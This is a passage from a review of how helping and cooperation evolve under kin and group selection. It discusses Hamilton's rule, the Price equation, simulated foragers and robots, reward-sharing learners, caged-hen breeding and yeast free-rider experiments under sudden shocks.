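
The researchers used the runs without the feeding action only to confirm that the settings were harsh. They did not compare infant survival with and without feeding under the same setting, a comparison that could have shown whether feeding at least kept more infants alive.

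The hardship also fell entirely on the recipients. Adults found food as easily in the harshest setting as in the mildest, so parents always had a chance to build up a surplus. In a drought, with plants sprouting at half the usual rate for a few thousand steps, parents would run short at the same time as their young. Each feeding would then move energy from an agent that could soon reproduce to one that might have to wait nearly 100 steps. Feeding might help a generation survive the drought, or it might kill parents along with their children. An experiment could test this by imposing the drought on evolved populations, blocking the feeding action in half of them, and counting the survivors.

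### Robots that shared with whoever was in the group

The foragers support only the direction of Hamilton's rule, because they fed others more when the benefit was greater. The simulated robots of Waibel and colleagues support the rule quantitatively, because they evolved to share food wherever relatedness exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit. This match is surprising because the usual derivations of the rule assume that each gene has a small effect and that genes act independently, and neither assumption held in the robots.

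After the last generation, the researchers altered single genes in thousands of robots and compared each alteration's effect with and without a second change elsewhere in the genome. The second change significantly changed the effect of the first in about 59% of cases. Many single alterations also had large effects on how well a robot foraged or how much it shared. In every treatment, Hamilton's rule still predicted when sharing would evolve.

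The robots did not choose whom to help, since a shared item always benefited everyone else in the group. To get a relatedness of 0.75, the researchers grouped seven clones with one stranger. Of the 56 ways to pick a giver and a receiver from such a group, 42 pair two clones (42/56 = 0.75). Sharing favoured kin only because the group consisted mostly of kin. The experiment therefore closely resembles limited dispersal, and it does not show what robots would do if they could tell clones from strangers.

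*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes another experiment with the same type of robot. One robot could push a small food token alone, but large tokens needed several robots pushing together. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which benefited them most individually, while related robots cooperated to push the large ones, even though this left them individually worse off. The robots helped by working together, so the result does not depend on a built-in option to give rewards away.

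When helping doesn't reach kin, agents can evolve to avoid it. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* tested the best of the robots that had evolved with random partners by making their partners invisible, so that the robots could help only by accident. They helped more often this way than when they could see their partners, which means that they had evolved to avoid helping rather than just being indifferent to it.

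### Learners with their relatives' rewards added in

Evolution needs many generations to produce concern for relatives. A designer can write it straight into the reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent an abstract genotype, which is just a list of numbers standing for genes. The similarity *h* of two agents is the share of positions at which their lists match. Agent *i* then learns from an inclusive reward,

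*r*ᵢ\* = *r*ᵢ + Σ *h*(*i*, *j*) *r*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over all other agents *j*. An agent counts its own reward in full, the reward of an identical agent in full as well, and the reward of an agent with no matching genes not at all.

Take two agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110. They match at three positions out of four, so *h* is 3/4, and each adds three quarters of the other's payoff to its own. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, in which helping costs 1 and gives the partner 4, the inclusive rewards are:

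| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 5.25 | 2 |
| Agent does not help | 3.25 | 0 |

Helping now increases an agent's reward by 2 whatever its partner does, so there is no longer a dilemma. In general, helping increases an agent's reward when *hb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness.

The substitution makes agents more generous than kin selection would, because *h* also counts matches that occur by chance. Two random lists of zeros and ones match at half their positions on average, so strangers have an average similarity of 0.5 and a relatedness of 0. Measured against that average, the similarity of 3/4 in the example amounts to a relatedness of 1/2. If a helper lost 0.4 of what the recipient gained, agents with the inclusive reward would help an average stranger, but natural selection would not favour such help.

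#### Sixty-four learners that recognise one another

The first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants each. Every agent played the prisoner's dilemma with every agent, including itself. The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent kept a table of estimated values for helping and not helping each opponent. After each encounter, it adjusted the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate but sometimes chose at random, less often as training went on.

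Each agent knew which opponent it faced but could not see the opponent's genotype or remember its past actions, so it had to learn from rewards alone whom to help. At each of three cost-to-benefit ratios, agents learned to help opponents whose similarity to them exceeded the ratio and to refuse the rest. With ordinary rewards, they learned to refuse everyone. The outcome was the same whether the population started with all helpers or all refusers.

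The inclusive reward makes this result nearly inevitable, since helping a given opponent adds *hb* − *c* to an agent's reward no matter what anyone else does. The experiment shows that simple learners find the answer by trial and error. It does not show that concern for relatives can emerge among learning agents, because the designers put that concern into the reward before training began.

The resulting pattern of help differs from that in the ethnocentrism model, where agents with the same tag help only one another. Suppose agent A has genotype 111111, B has 111100 and C has 001111. A matches each of the others at four of six positions, but B and C match each other at only two. If a helper loses half as much as the recipient gains, A exchanges help with both B and C, but B and C do not help each other. Rosseau and colleagues consider such overlapping groups the main attraction of their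 approach.

Selectivity lowers the payoffs in this population. When the cost of helping is 0.6 of the benefit, each agent helps 21 of the other 63 and receives help from the same 21. If every agent helped all the others, each would earn three times as much, while an isolated agent would earn nothing. The selective learners therefore rank between universal helpers and isolated agents in normal conditions, as selective helpers did in the ethnocentrism model.

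#### Communities with one strategy for everyone

The second experiment removed recognition, so each agent had to learn a single action to use with all its neighbours on a network. There were eight genotypes of three genes each, and the eight agents with the same genotype formed a community. The researchers varied how likely agents were to have links outside their community compared with inside it, while keeping the average number of neighbours at nine.

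When outside links are a tenth as likely as inside ones, an agent has on average five neighbours with its own genotype and four with others. Their average similarity to the agent is about 0.75, so helping everyone is worthwhile if the benefit is at least 1.34 times the cost. When outside links are just as likely as inside ones, only one neighbour in nine shares the agent's genotype, average similarity falls to 0.49, and the benefit has to be about twice the cost.

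Accordingly, more of the reward-sharing learners cooperated when communities were more closed and when the benefit was larger relative to the cost. They also cooperated more than learners with ordinary rewards, some of whom cooperated too. Under ordinary rewards, refusing to cooperate always earns a higher reward, so those who cooperated probably hadn't finished learning. Incomplete learning may also explain a little of the cooperation among the reward-sharing learners.

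Since these agents could not tell one neighbour from another, the experiment reproduces among learners the effect that birthplace had among the evolved foragers.

#### Rewards for survival

Payoffs in these games never run out and agents never die, so the games don't test survival. Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents gather food and water, fight and reproduce. They expect that when resources are plentiful, any two agents with at least one gene in common will cooperate, and that as the population grows and resources become scarce, agents will favour close relatives over distant ones. If they are right, agents would help a narrower set of relatives during a shortage, when more agents need help. Nobody has yet tested the prediction.

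The choice of reward would also affect what counts as a loss. One proposed reward gives an agent credit at each step for every related genotype that still has at least one living carrier. Another gives credit for every living carrier. Suppose a shock kills nine of the ten agents with some genotype. Under the first reward, the survivor's credit for its own genotype doesn't change, while under the second it falls by nine tenths. Agents trained on the first reward would have a reason to keep a few relatives alive in safe places and accept heavy losses among the others. Such a group could be very hard to wipe out and still lose most of its output in every crisis.

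### Relatedness as relative importance

Engineers who build teams of robots have borrowed Hamilton's rule for another purpose. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the observation that a team is robust because the remaining robots can carry on when one breaks down. They ask whether a robot should sometimes take on a cost or a risk for the good of the team. In place of offspring they count progress towards a goal, and they define the relatedness of robot *i* to robot *j* as

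*r*ᵢⱼ = *w*ⱼ / *w*ᵢ,

where *w* is the importance of each robot's task.

This ratio compares the importance of the robots' tasks, which need not be shared or similar. Two identical robots have low relatedness in one direction and high relatedness in the other if one has a more important job, while two different robots have a relatedness of 1 if their jobs matter equally. Unlike genetic relatedness, the ratio can exceed 1. Multiplying both sides of the rule *r*ᵢⱼ*B* > *C* by *w*ᵢ shows that robot *i* gives way when *w*ⱼ*B* > *w*ᵢ*C*, which is when doing so increases the pair's importance-weighted progress. Each robot that follows the rule therefore serves a team objective, whether or not the robots are alike.

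In the simplest demonstration, two simulated robots have to swap places while a repelling force keeps them apart. If each heads straight for its goal, they get stuck in the middle. Under the rule, robots of equal importance work their way around each other, but if one is less important, it backs up and takes the longer detour. In another demonstration with eight robots, one has an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000, and the rest 1. The others clear a path for the most important robot, some by moving away from their own goals. Butler and Egerstedt prove that the weighted total of progress converges, provided that influence between robots runs both ways, but with weights this uneven the total barely reflects how the six robots with an importance of 1 fare.

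The robots in this work follow a hand-written controller, so they neither learn nor evolve. No robot breaks down in the simulations, although breakdowns motivated the project.

#### Lending robots and sharing out danger

*Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (2025) applies Hamilton's rule to whole teams. A team hands over robots when the receiving team's gain, weighted by the importance of its mission, exceeds the giver's loss. Karam, Lin and colleagues extended this to robots with different abilities in *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026). Finding the best assignment then becomes too slow for large teams, so they trained a neural network to imitate optimal assignments and restricted it to transfers that the rule allows.

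They tested the network with 15 physical robots fighting modelled fires. They ran each of five trials twice, once with the network moving robots between teams and once with fixed teams. The teams that exchanged members brought the fires down to the stopping threshold in all five trials, while the fixed teams did so in two. Fixed teams are a fair stand-in for isolated groups, so this is one of the few comparisons of its kind. But the outcomes differed in only three trials, and if neither method were better, the network would come out ahead in all three by chance one time in eight. Also, the fires were the teams' assigned task, no robot failed, and nothing unexpected happened to a team that had been working normally.

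Two further papers deal with danger. In *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler, Tan and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents can give up some of their own safety margin to protect neighbours whose safety matters more. In *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026), four simulated robots map an area with two hazards. In one configuration, two robots have a value of 40 and two have a value of 15. A robot valued at 15 counts a gain to a robot valued at 40 as 2.67 times a gain to itself, while a robot valued at 40 counts a gain to a robot valued at 15 as 0.375 times a gain to itself.

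The researchers compared the altruistic planner with a selfish one, in which each robot considered only its own gains and risks, over 50 trials for each of five configurations. The altruistic teams mapped the area about as well, and their robots kept farther apart. When the team included high-value robots, the altruistic planner also reduced the team's total risk, weighted by each robot's value. It did this largely by sending low-value robots near the hazards, which shifted danger to them from the high-value robots.

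That could make a team more robust, if losing a cheap robot harms the mission less than losing an expensive one. But in these simulations, a hazard only subtracts points from a robot's score, and the robot keeps mapping however much danger it has passed through. Since the model already describes the hazard as a probability of failure, a simple, direct test would be to disable robots at that rate and compare how much of the area the survivors map under each planner.

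### One altered robot in each group

None of these experiments disturbed a trained or evolved group and measured what the group lost. The foragers that lacked kin recognition had evolved without it from the start, rather than losing it later.

In the closest thing to a disturbance, Waibel and colleagues altered one gene in one robot in each of 4,000 groups after the last generation and counted how many food items that robot then collected. They did this in two treatments. In one, relatedness was 0.25 and the cost-to-benefit ratio was 0.75, so the robots had evolved to keep their food. In the other, relatedness was 0.75 and the ratio was 0.25, so the robots had evolved to share. The alteration significantly changed collecting, but not sharing, in 2,524 of the 4,000 robots from selfish populations and in only 376 of the 4,000 from sharing populations.

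These figures don't show that altruistic groups are more robust. Changes of more than 25% in the number of items collected were about equally common in the two treatments, affecting 40% of robots in the selfish populations and 44% in the sharing ones. The treatments therefore differed in how many changes were statistically significant, but hardly at all in how many were large. The counts also combine improvements with declines. Most importantly, they cover only the altered robot. In a sharing group, a robot that can no longer collect food still receives a share of what the other seven collect, and the researchers did not measure how much this made up for its loss.

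## Selection between groups: caged hens and shared reward functions

The evolved foragers and robots competed as individuals to leave offspring, but groups can compete too. Under group selection, helping can spread through a population even while it becomes less common within every group. Biologists who track selection within and between groups together call this multilevel selection.

### Gains between groups, losses within them

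In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. For groups of equal size it reads

*W* Δ*P* = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + E(*w*ᵢ Δ*p*ᵢ).

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of cooperators in group *i*, *w*ᵢ is the average number of offspring its members have, and *P* and *W* are the same quantities for the whole population. Δ is the change over one generation. The covariance is the between-group term, which is positive when groups with more cooperators have more offspring. The within-group term averages the changes inside the groups, weighting each by *w*ᵢ.

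In a simple example, two groups have ten members each, with eight cooperators in group A and two in group B. Each member has 10 offspring, plus 5 times its group's share of cooperators, minus 1 if it cooperates. Offspring behave like their parents.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 13 | 10 | |
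| Offspring per non-cooperator | 14 | 11 | |
| Cooperators after | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because group A produces more of the next generation. Group A's members average 13.2 offspring and group B's average 10.8, against 12 in the whole population. Each group differs from the population average by 1.2 in offspring and 0.3 in its share of cooperators, so the between-group term is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The within-group term is −0.16. The two terms add up to 0.20, and dividing by the average of 12 offspring gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points.

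With five cooperators in each group, the between-group term would be zero and the overall share of cooperators would fall to 47.9%. Even groups A and B would eventually lose their cooperators if they continued separately, since the share falls in both every generation. For cooperation to last, something has to keep making some groups more cooperative than others, such as groups splitting unevenly.

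According to *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in the 1960s that cooperation is favoured because cooperative groups are fitter, an argument that omits the advantage selfish members have within each group. The Price equation includes both effects. However, Frank (2025) points out in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that its two-level form is true by definition. It rearranges the definition of an average and holds however one divides a population into groups. Predicting whether cooperation will spread therefore requires a model of how groups grow, split and die.

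### When one cooperator can take over

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, built a minimal model of this kind. The population consists of *m* groups. At each step one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its payoff. The offspring usually joins its parent's group but moves to another group with probability λ. When a group reaches its maximum size *n*, it splits in two with probability *q*, and a randomly chosen group dies out, keeping the number of groups at *m*. If the full group doesn't split, one of its members dies instead.

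Helping costs the helper *c* and provides a benefit *b*, which the other members of its group share. Now suppose a single cooperator appears in a population of defectors. Its descendants are more likely to take over than those of a mutant that makes no difference to payoffs if

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* + λ/*q*.

With 50 groups of up to 50 members and no migration, the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. With 500 such groups, it only has to be more than 1.1 times the cost. If offspring migrate with the same probability as full groups split, the required ratio rises by 1 in either case.

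Without migration, the condition is equivalent to (*b* − *c*)*m* > *cn*, which reflects two successive contests. The cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group, where each loses *c* and has no advantage over the defectors it helps. The larger the group, the more this loss reduces their chances. An all-cooperator group then has an advantage of *b* − *c* per member over the other groups, and this advantage matters more when there are more groups to displace. Migration makes it harder for cooperation to spread because a defector that enters a cooperative group is more likely to take it over than a cooperator that enters a group of defectors.

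The formula assumes that there are many large groups and that payoffs only slightly affect reproduction. It also assumes that splitting and migration are rare enough for each group to become all cooperators or all defectors before the next such event.

### The dispute with kin selection

Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a process distinct from kin selection and questioned whether kin selection methods could yield their condition. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, derived the condition with those methods. Splitting and migration are so rare in the model that all members of a group descend from one recent ancestor by the time either happens, so relatedness is 1 when groups compete.

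Lehmann and colleagues then analysed a more conventional life cycle, in which all adults breed at the same time and then die, and groups divide every generation. The condition had the same form, with the average number of migrants per group in place of λ/*q*. They concluded that the two models make different assumptions about life cycles but involve the same mechanism, and that calling group selection a separate mechanism only creates confusion.

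The two groups of ten show how the accounts agree. The total variance in who cooperates is 0.25, and differences between the groups make up 0.09 of it, so relatedness within groups is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. A cooperator adds half an offspring to each of its group's ten members, including itself, for a total benefit of 5. Relatedness times benefit is 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1, so Hamilton's rule correctly predicts that cooperation spreads. Multiplying the difference between 1.8 and 1 by the variance of 0.25 gives 0.20, the same total as the Price equation.

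Critics of this reconciliation accept the mathematics but question how much it explains. In *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that it shows only that two statistical formalisms are equivalent and leaves open what causes the change. To restore the biological distinctions that the equivalence hides, he proposes a "K-G space" that places populations by how closely interacting individuals are related and how sharply the population divides into groups. On this view, a loose network of relatives differs from a set of closed groups even if the same equation describes both. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, a long-standing advocate of group selection, puts more weight on the equivalence. In *Master Class*, a published conversation with Birch, he calls it the consensus among specialists and agrees with about half of Birch's analysis.

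Whether help spreads depends more on who competes with whom than on which label is used. In the two models that Lehmann and colleagues analysed, new groups compete across the whole population, so relatives do not crowd one another out. If individuals instead compete with their neighbours, the extra offspring produced through help displace other relatives. When all adults die after breeding, this can completely cancel the benefit of helping, so high relatedness alone does not guarantee that help spreads.

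### Breeding hens by the cage

The animal breeder William Muir applied selection between groups to caged hens. *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (Muir, 1996) describes his programme, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorn chickens and aimed to raise survival and egg production. Hens that share a cage compete and peck at each other, sometimes fatally, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers may pick birds that do well at the expense of their cage mates. Muir instead housed each sire family, the daughters of one cock, together in a cage, and selected or rejected the whole family.

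Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Muir also kept an unselected control line with about as many breeding birds, housed one to a cage. According to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, the selected hens lived nine to a cage, and their mortality in the sixth generation was similar to that of the control hens. The selected line also became more productive in shared cages and lost fewer feathers.

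This comparison is unusually relevant because the control hens lived alone, much like isolated agents. Selection raised the survival of hens in groups to about that of hens living alone, but not clearly above it. The hens need not have helped each other to produce this improvement, since the figures would be the same if they had merely stopped injuring their cage mates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selecting whole groups can remove much of the harm their members do to one another, but weaker evidence about any benefit of mutual aid.

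The control line differed from the selected line in both breeding and housing, so it cannot show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages in the sixth generation. Muir and his co-workers later separated the two factors in companion studies with the same main title as the original paper. Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of selected, unselected and commercial hens, all with intact beaks, in single cages and cages of twelve. For each stock, they used 48 shared cages and 48 sets of four adjacent single cages.

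Kin selection explains the hens just as well as group selection does. Cage mates had the same father, so a gene that made a hen less harmful to others protected sisters likely to carry the same gene. Other experiments show that artificial group selection can work without putting families together. In one that the review describes, Michael Wade put flour beetles into groups at random and selected for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups changed population size in both directions, while selecting individuals had no effect. Charles Goodnight found the same contrast for leaf area in the plant *Arabidopsis*, though neither researcher selected for helping.

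Muir's figures come from ordinary housing, where crowding was a permanent condition. In another companion study, Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) added a perturbation by exposing selected, control and commercial hens, in single and shared cages, to heat and cold. They expected the selected hens to react less strongly to stress and therefore to lay more eggs and die less often. A study of immune responses in the same series, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), used 0 °C at 33 weeks of age and two episodes of 38 °C at 44 weeks, which gives an idea of the severity.

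Such a trial is easier to interpret with both kinds of cage. If selected hens lost less than control hens only in shared cages, the likely reason would be how cage mates treat each other. If they also lost less in single cages, selection may have produced hardier birds.

### Five learners with one reward function

Unlike a chicken, a learning agent has separate parts that a designer can select by different standards. In 2019, Wang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used this separation to train agents for the games Harvest, where players must pick apples with restraint, and Cleanup, where someone must leave the apples to clean a river. They kept a population of 50 policies and ran 500 copies of a game in parallel, each with five players drawn from that population.

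Each player learned from its own points in the game plus an internal reward. A tiny neural network, called a reward network, calculated this reward from the points that all five players had recently received. A point lost half its weight after about 27 steps. The policies learned during play, while the reward networks changed only through evolution. From time to time, the training program overwrote low-scoring networks with slightly altered copies of better ones.

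The researchers varied who owned a reward network, how they scored it, and how they chose the players for each game:

| Reward network | Players in a game | Total score of the five players |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Similarly cooperative | The same |
| One each, scored by its owner's points | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
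| One each, scored by its owner's points | Similarly cooperative | Very high in both games |
| One for all five, scored by the group's points | Random | As high as with similarly cooperative players |

The baseline of 400 in Harvest is what five players collect if they all pick apples as fast as they can. In Cleanup, a score of 0 means almost nobody cleaned the river enough for apples to grow.

Individual reward networks failed with random partners because of selection within groups, which the within-group term measures. A player whose network rewards it for other players' apples tends to clean the river while the others eat, so it collects fewer points than they do and evolution removes its network. If all five players have the same reward network, networks differ only between groups and the within-group term is zero, as it nearly is in Traulsen and Nowak's model once each group has become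 uniform.

Grouping similarly cooperative players together works by making groups differ more. The researchers ranked players in Cleanup by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last game, and players in Harvest by how far their score fell below the group's average. This method requires a reliable measure of cooperation, which agents in such games don't normally have. It also failed without reward networks, probably because each policy was still learning from its own points and could learn to stop cleaning before selection had time to favour the policies that cleaned.

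The shared networks did as well as the inequality aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand. In Cleanup, evolution produced a simple solution that rewarded a player when others were rewarded. This resembles the inclusive reward of Rosseau and colleagues, except that nobody had specified it in advance. The networks for Harvest combined two large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that this game needed a more complex reward to keep players from overexploiting the apples, though they infer this from the weights and did not test it separately. A version based on players' expected future points did worse and was less stable.

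Wang and colleagues say their scheme differs from standard group selection, in which individuals make up a group and their fate is tied to it. In their scheme, policies constantly switch between reward networks, and each policy succeeds or fails by its own points even though it learns from a network selected for the group's total. They compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm that spreads because the groups that follow it succeed, regardless of how any one member does.

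These results concern performance in normal conditions. The comparison groups were selfish learners on a shared map, not isolated agents, and nobody changed the games or replaced trained players to see how much worse a group would do. The players also knew everyone's exact points. A group whose restraint depends on that information could be vulnerable if it became noisy or false, and the researchers proposed adding noise and deception as next steps. The reported error bands show only how much agents within a population differed, so they are little help in judging how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

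### Groups on a ring and colonies with changing members

Two models from 2026 add features missing from earlier work. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) makes cooperation a disadvantage both within groups and between them. Its model places 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals each on a ring. Individuals play a prisoner's dilemma with the other members of their group, and each group plays one with its two neighbours. A group's level of cooperation is the average of its members' levels, so a cooperative group scores less than a selfish one with the same neighbours.

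Whether cooperation survives depends on how groups replace each other. In one version, the highest-scoring groups on the ring are the most likely to split, and one half replaces a randomly chosen neighbour. Cooperation disappears even if selection within groups is switched off, because high-scoring groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, so their offspring mostly replace other cooperators. Competition between relatives for the same places cancels the benefits of helping in much the same way.

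Cooperation can persist if the splitting group instead replaces the worse of its two neighbours. It can also persist, usually at a somewhat lower level, if a group dies and its better neighbour replaces it. The group that splits or dies can even be chosen at random, as long as selection operates between neighbours. Cooperation also reaches higher levels when groups split more unevenly, because this creates larger differences between groups, on which the between-group term in the Price equation depends.

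The model explains how cooperation can last, but it doesn't show whether cooperation makes groups productive, because Ispolatov and colleagues gave every group the same average birth rate. Cooperative groups therefore grow no larger than selfish ones. Groups die throughout a run under the model's normal rules, without any change in conditions.

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, let agents be born and die within each colony while selection acted on the colony as a whole. A colony has up to 50 simulated agents. Agents use energy to move, and an agent gains energy by "grazing" when it moves less than the colony's average. When two agents overlap, energy flows automatically from the one with more to the one with less. An agent that keeps enough energy for long enough produces a child and gives it half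 of its energy, while one that stays short of energy for too long dies.

All agents in a colony share some parts of their neural controllers and a small network that determines how children differ from their parents. Selection between 50 colonies shaped these shared parts over 2,000 generations. It favoured colonies whose members took in more energy by grazing than they spent, with a small bonus for longer lives. Energy passed between members did not count towards a colony's score, since it stays within the colony.

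Scores rose and then levelled off, and agents received more energy from each other even though selection did not reward this directly. Late in a longer run, some agents lived mainly by grazing and others mainly by exchange. Individuals kept switching between these roles, but the proportions in the colony stayed roughly stable. When the researchers replaced both the evolved shared controller with a random one and the evolved mutation network with random noise, net energy intake stayed near zero. Colonies with the evolved controller and random mutations did almost as well as those with both evolved parts.

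Some of this division of roles follows from the rules. If every agent stood still, none would move less than average, so none could graze. A colony therefore needs differences in movement to gain any energy. The increase in exchange is also hard to interpret, because the researchers averaged it over all 50 possible places in a colony, occupied or not. A colony with more living members would show more exchange even if each member received the same amount. The researchers did not run the model with exchange switched off, which would have shown whether the transfers kept more agents alive.

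Chaturvedi and colleagues describe roles that persist as members of a colony die and others replace them, and the colony does keep working through this turnover. But members die at a rate set by the same rules under which the colonies evolved, and the researchers never removed a large part of a colony at once. Five members of each colony are also immortal, so no colony can die out.

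## Yeast populations with and without free riders under a sudden shock

Most of the simulations did not test which groups recover after they have settled and then lost nearly all their members in a day. This test is easy to run on many groups of microbes. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) ran it with budding yeast, comparing populations made up entirely of cooperators to populations that also contained free riders.

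### Sugar that leaks to the neighbours

Yeast prefers the simple sugars glucose and fructose. To live on sucrose (table sugar), a cell must first break it down with an enzyme called invertase, which it releases into the space just outside its membrane. The cell keeps only about 1% of the resulting glucose and fructose, and the rest drifts away to other cells. The producer therefore uses energy to make the enzyme, while its neighbours get most of the benefit.

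A single gene, *SUC2*, encodes invertase. Sanchez and Gore used one yeast strain with the gene and one without it. Cells without the gene make no invertase and live on sugar that producers release, so they are free riders. The two strains glowed in different colours, so the researchers could count each one.

The cultures grew in small wells of sucrose solution on a shaking plate. Each day, after 23.5 hours of growth, the researchers moved 1/667 of each culture into fresh solution. This dilution acts as a death rate. A population shrinks from one day to the next unless it grows at least 667-fold, which takes a little over nine doublings.

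Which strain grows faster depends on how crowded the well is. When producers are sparse, the liquid contains little sugar, so producers grow slowly on the 1% of their sugar that they keep, and free riders grow even more slowly. When producers are dense, there is enough sugar for both strains, and free riders grow faster because they don't make the enzyme. The free riders' share therefore rises in a crowded well until there are too few producers to supply enough sugar. The population then shrinks, producers regain their share, and growth picks up again.

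Sanchez and Gore followed 60 cultures that started with different densities and different shares of producers. Some died out, and the rest spiralled towards a stable mixture of both strains. In their commentary *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, Allen and Nowak (2013) relate this coexistence to the snowdrift game rather than the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, the best move is the opposite of the partner's.

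### Equal in size, unequal in survival

The stable mixture contained only 8.6% producers, yet it was almost as dense as a population of only producers. The researchers then made conditions worse in three ways, testing six populations of each kind each time.

| | Producers only | Producers and free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Density before the change (cells per microlitre) | 59,600 | 57,800 |
| Share of producers | 100% | 8.6% |
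| Survived one dilution of 32,000-fold | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Survived a lasting jump from 667-fold to 1,739-fold daily dilution | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Survived the same increase in two steps | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The populations' densities before the change differ by 3%, which is within the measurement error, so based on density alone, one would have expected them to do equally well.

The 32,000-fold dilution was 48 times as severe as the normal one and lasted one day. At the densities in the table, a well of producers restarted with about 370 cells. A mixed well restarted with about 360, but only about 31 of them made the enzyme. Each group had only six populations, but all six producer populations survived and none of the mixed ones did. If free riders had made no difference and six of the twelve populations were going to survive anyway, the chance that all six survivors would be producer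 populations was 1 in 924.

Sanchez and Gore repeated the test at ten shock strengths and found that mixed populations withstood shocks only about a fifth as strong as populations without free riders did. They call this a difference in resilience, and the word fits here too, because the populations differed in whether they could grow back after the dilution removed the same fraction of each.

The lasting jump shows that the speed of a change can matter as much as its size. When the researchers raised the dilution to 1,333-fold on day 2 and then to 1,739-fold on day 12, every mixed population survived, whereas going straight to the final dilution had killed five of six. A preprint of the paper suggests that the ten days at the intermediate dilution gave the populations time to shift towards producers before the second step. This fits Sanchez and Gore's model, which predicts that a mixture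 settles at a higher share of producers in harsher conditions.

A later experiment with the same kind of mixture supports this. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, grew separate cultures at different daily dilutions. In harsher conditions, free riders became scarcer and producers became more numerous because they had less competition. Producers were most numerous just below the dilution at which whole populations collapsed, about 2,000-fold.

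### The minimum density

Even without free riders, a population of producers can die out if it is too sparse. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, studied this effect in producer-only populations. They started cultures at many densities, diluted each by a fixed factor every day, and tracked whether it grew or shrank.

At a daily dilution of 250-fold, the cultures always settled at a stable density. Between 500-fold and 1,600-fold, cultures that started above a critical density settled at a stable level, and those that started below it went extinct. At higher dilutions, all the cultures died out. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, in which a sparse population shrinks because its members need one another.

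As the dilution increased, the critical density rose and the stable density fell, so a population in harsh conditions could look settled while being close to the critical density. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding salt for one day to stable populations at dilutions between 250-fold and 825-fold. Those at the lower dilutions recovered, while those at the higher dilutions went extinct.

Free riders make a yeast population more likely to die out after a sudden shock because they add to its size but do nothing to feed it. Suppose a population of 1,000 cells needs at least 100 producers to survive. If all the cells are producers, the population recovers from a shock that cuts it to 150. If half are free riders, the same shock leaves only 75 producers, and the population dies out.

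By this arithmetic, a mixture with 8.6% producers should need about 12 times as many cells as a population of only producers. The measured difference in the shock the two populations could withstand was about fivefold. The example correctly predicts the direction of the effect but is too simple to predict its size, because the strains also compete and their shares change from day to day.

The existence of a tipping point is better established than its exact value, which depends on the set-up. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, producers survived at 1,739-fold dilution, above the range where Dai and colleagues found survivors. A later experiment with a similar yeast system, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, found a stable population at 1,400-fold and extinction at 1,600-fold, and estimated the tipping point at about 1,505-fold.

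Yeast also needs a minimum density to grow under a different stress, cold. In *Slowest possible replicative life at frigid temperatures for yeast*, populations at 5 °C failed to grow if they started with about 300 cells per millilitre but grew if they started with more than 900. The growing populations released glutathione, a molecule that removes harmful forms of oxygen. Liquid from a dense culture also enabled a sparse one to grow, which shows that the sparse cells lacked something that other cells release.

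### When needing others is a handicap

Organisms that rely on each other's help need a minimum density to survive, whereas those that need no help do not. This counts against the claim that helpers withstand trouble better than agents that act alone. In *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, Goldberg and Friedman (2021) explored this by simulating a sudden rise in the death rate, after which a population would die out unless a better-adapted mutant appeared and spread in time.

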